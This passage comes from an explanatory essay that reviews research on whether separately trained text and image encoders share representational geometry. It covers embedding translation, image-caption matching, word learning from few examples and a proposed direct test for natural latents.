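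Jha, Zhang and colleagues tried this with text encoders, which turn a passage into a list of numbers called an embedding (*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, 2025). Their translator, vec2vec, trains on a million embeddings from each of two encoders, with different passages for each. It learns translations that another network can't distinguish from real embeddings, that return to the original embedding when translated back, and that preserve the similarities between passages. They then translated the embeddings of new passages and checked how often the nearest embedding in the other space came from the same passage.

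The experiment used five text encoders, which gives 20 directions of translation. Three of the encoders were built on BERT, an earlier model. For the six directions among these three, comparing untranslated embeddings already identified the right passage at least 99 per cent of the time. The first three rows of the table cover only the other 14 directions, and the last row adds CLIP, an encoder trained on images as well as text.

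| Passages | Candidates | Range of accuracy | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training text | 8,192 | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Tweets | 800 | 0.53 to 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 0.01 to 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Same source, translated to or from CLIP | 8,192 | 0.00 to 0.72 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 0.01 is still about 80 times chance when there are 8,192 candidates. But the method is unstable, so these are the best results from several training runs for each pair.

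Jha and colleagues also tested single concepts by comparing translated medical records with descriptions of diseases. Across the same 14 directions, a correct description was among the ten closest for 9 to 36 per cent of the records. When the same encoder embedded both the records and the descriptions, the figure was 76 to 100 per cent. Very few of these diseases appeared in the translator's training data, so any success suggests that it had learned something general, though it lost most of the information about particular diseases.

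A much simpler method works at least as well on ordinary text. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) grouped each encoder's embeddings into clusters, matched clusters across encoders by comparing the similarities among each encoder's clusters, and then refined a linear map. The map picked the right passage at least 96 per cent of the time in all 20 directions, and computing it took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. As in the main vec2vec test, both encoders' passages came from one dataset, so the two sets covered the same subjects in the same proportions.

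A translated embedding can be some way off and still be closer to the right passage than to any other, so high accuracy doesn't require the two spaces to have the same shape. The average cosine between Dar's translated embeddings and the correct ones was only 0.49 to 0.71, or angles of about 45 to 60 degrees, though Dar notes that the data preparation lowers these figures.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, found a similar limit. They grouped pairs of texts by their distance in one encoder's space and measured how well those distances correlated with the same pairs' distances in another encoder's space. In one collection, the correlation was above 0.8 for close pairs but near zero for distant ones. The grouping may account for part of this drop, since distances vary less within a group than overall. Chen and colleagues also proved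 that encoders which minimise an idealised contrastive objective preserve short distances up to a scale factor.

### From photographs to captions

Translation between images and text is a harder test, because the encoders have learned from different kinds of data. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) used seven image encoders and three language models, and gave their method no information about which caption belonged to which photograph. The method first matches clusters of photographs to clusters of captions, as Dar's does. It then alternates between pairing individual items and finding the rotation that best fits those pairs.

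On average, 15.4 per cent of captions ranked above the correct one, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The translation could therefore find roughly the right kind of caption but seldom the exact one. Vec2vec was generally close to chance. CLIP, which learned from 400 million photographs with their captions, had an error of 0.06 per cent.

Some of these errors come from the search for a translation rather than from differences between the encoders. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, repeated the search for the 21 pairings of seven image encoders with three text encoders, using five random seeds for each. The search failed in 68 of the 105 cases, meaning that more than 5 per cent of captions ranked above the correct one. They then combined the image encoders into one space and the text encoders into another, searched for a single translation between the two,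 and derived from it a linear map for each original pair. None of the 105 cases failed, and the average error fell from 14.6 to 1.0 per cent.

The encoders were the same in both experiments, so the failed pairs must have had a usable translation that the first search missed. Combining encoders probably helps because each one distorts the relations between photographs in its own way, and adding them together makes what they share stand out. The combined spaces had a CKA of 0.73, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for the original pairs.

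*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that image and language representations can't be linearly aligned, and that larger models won't change this because the data cause it. This claim and Yin and colleagues' results could both be true, because a linear map can rank the correct caption near the top without making the two representations equal, and captions leave out much of what a photograph shows.

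### Learning words from a few examples

Wentworth and Lorell's main evidence about people is that children learn a word from a handful of examples. Learning an arbitrary way of sorting images into "apple" and "not apple" would take billions of labels, even counting only the images a person sees in a lifetime. Someone who sees three images a second for 16 hours a day over 80 years sees about five billion, and would need about as many labels. The usual calculation gives a much larger number because it counts every possible image, and most possible images are meaningless noise.

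A better objection is that any finite learner rules out most ways of sorting images before it sees anything. A network with a trillion parameters of 64 bits each can represent at most 2^(64 trillion) of the 2^(2^8,000,000) possible sortings, so its size alone excludes nearly all of them. We can therefore infer little about the world from the enormous number of possible sortings. But picking out one of the remaining sortings could still take up to 64 trillion bits, and a yes-or-no label provides at most one. Children must narrow the choice much further, through more specific inborn tendencies, what they see without labels, or both.

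A learner can work out what a word means from a few examples if the list of candidate concepts is short enough. Suppose a child already has 10,000 concepts and hears "apple" in a scene that contains examples of ten of them, which leaves ten possible meanings. If the child hears the word again in an unrelated scene with ten concepts, the chance that any of the nine wrong meanings is present again is less than 1 per cent. Two scenes are therefore nearly always enough, if the child already has the concept the parent means.

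Shared biology could explain why people consider the correct meaning when they learn a word, so their success can't show whether a different kind of learner would consider the same candidate meanings. Testing that requires learners without a human brain.

Image encoders trained without labels or captions are one such case. Schnaus and colleagues used their translation to assign photographs to classes by name. They chose the right class out of ten 47 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The image encoders must have grouped some everyday objects in much the same way as words do. This is evidence against the view that only a human brain could form such categories, but people took the photographs, wrote the text and chose the classes.

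Agreement also seems better for common objects than for specialised ones. When Yin and colleagues combined their encoders, accuracy rose most on two collections of general object categories. It remained poor for models of aircraft and traffic signs, even when they fitted the translation with known pairs. This may be partly because the photographs and captions they used for fitting mostly depict everyday scenes.

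Researchers can also compare human and model object concepts by asking both people and models which of three objects is the odd one out. Given a robin, a sparrow and a bus, almost any learner would choose the bus, so that question tests only a coarse distinction. A robin, a sparrow and a penguin make a harder test, because the answer depends on how the learner organises the concept of a bird.

Comparisons with brain recordings are less direct. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a review, describes a study in which researchers fitted a linear map on about 90 per cent of a set of words and used it to predict brain representations of the rest accurately. Such a map may succeed on "sparrow" just by placing it near "robin", so the result is stronger evidence for a shared arrangement of words than for a match between particular variables.

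### How to test for natural latents directly

None of these methods measures mediation and redundancy together. A direct test could use the first and second halves of many documents as X1 and X2, and a network's features as candidate latents. For each feature, Λ would record whether that feature is active anywhere in the document.

To test redundancy, we would train one predictor to guess Λ from only the first half and another to guess it from only the second. Each predictor's average loss on new documents, in bits, is an upper estimate of the remaining uncertainty about Λ. We would have to compare this loss with the feature's entropy, because a feature that is active in 1 per cent of documents has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so its redundancy error would be tiny even if neither half contained any information about it.

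Mediation is harder to test, because no single feature of this kind could pass. A latent can't account for more shared information than its own entropy, so a yes-or-no feature can explain at most 1 bit. The two halves of a document may share much more, such as its subject, style and the names of many people. We would have to collect all the features that either half reveals and test them together. This is close to the method that turns a condensation into natural latents, in which many small latents jointly explain what the observables share.

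Once we know these features, we would measure how much the first half still helps to predict the second. We would train one predictor of the second half that sees only the features, and another that also sees the first half. The difference between their losses estimates the mediation error. This estimate could be too high, or it could be too low because a weak predictor fails to use the first half, which would make the features look like a perfect mediator. To check for this, we could train the same kind of predictor on the first half without the features. It should find plenty of information shared between the halves.

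Kleinman and colleagues' experiment with coloured shapes comes close to the redundancy half of this test, but they knew the shared factors in advance and designed their network to separate them. In an ordinary network, we would also need to repeat the measurements with random weights, because features that just copy the input could pass the redundancy test.

The final step would be to compare networks. If both networks' collected features have small errors, then by the mediator theorem each collection nearly determines the other. If the minimality and maximality arguments are right, separately trained networks will also represent these variables in a simple form, so features that both halves reveal should recur across networks more often than equally active features that only one half reveals. If they recur no more often, redundancy is not what makes networks learn the same features.
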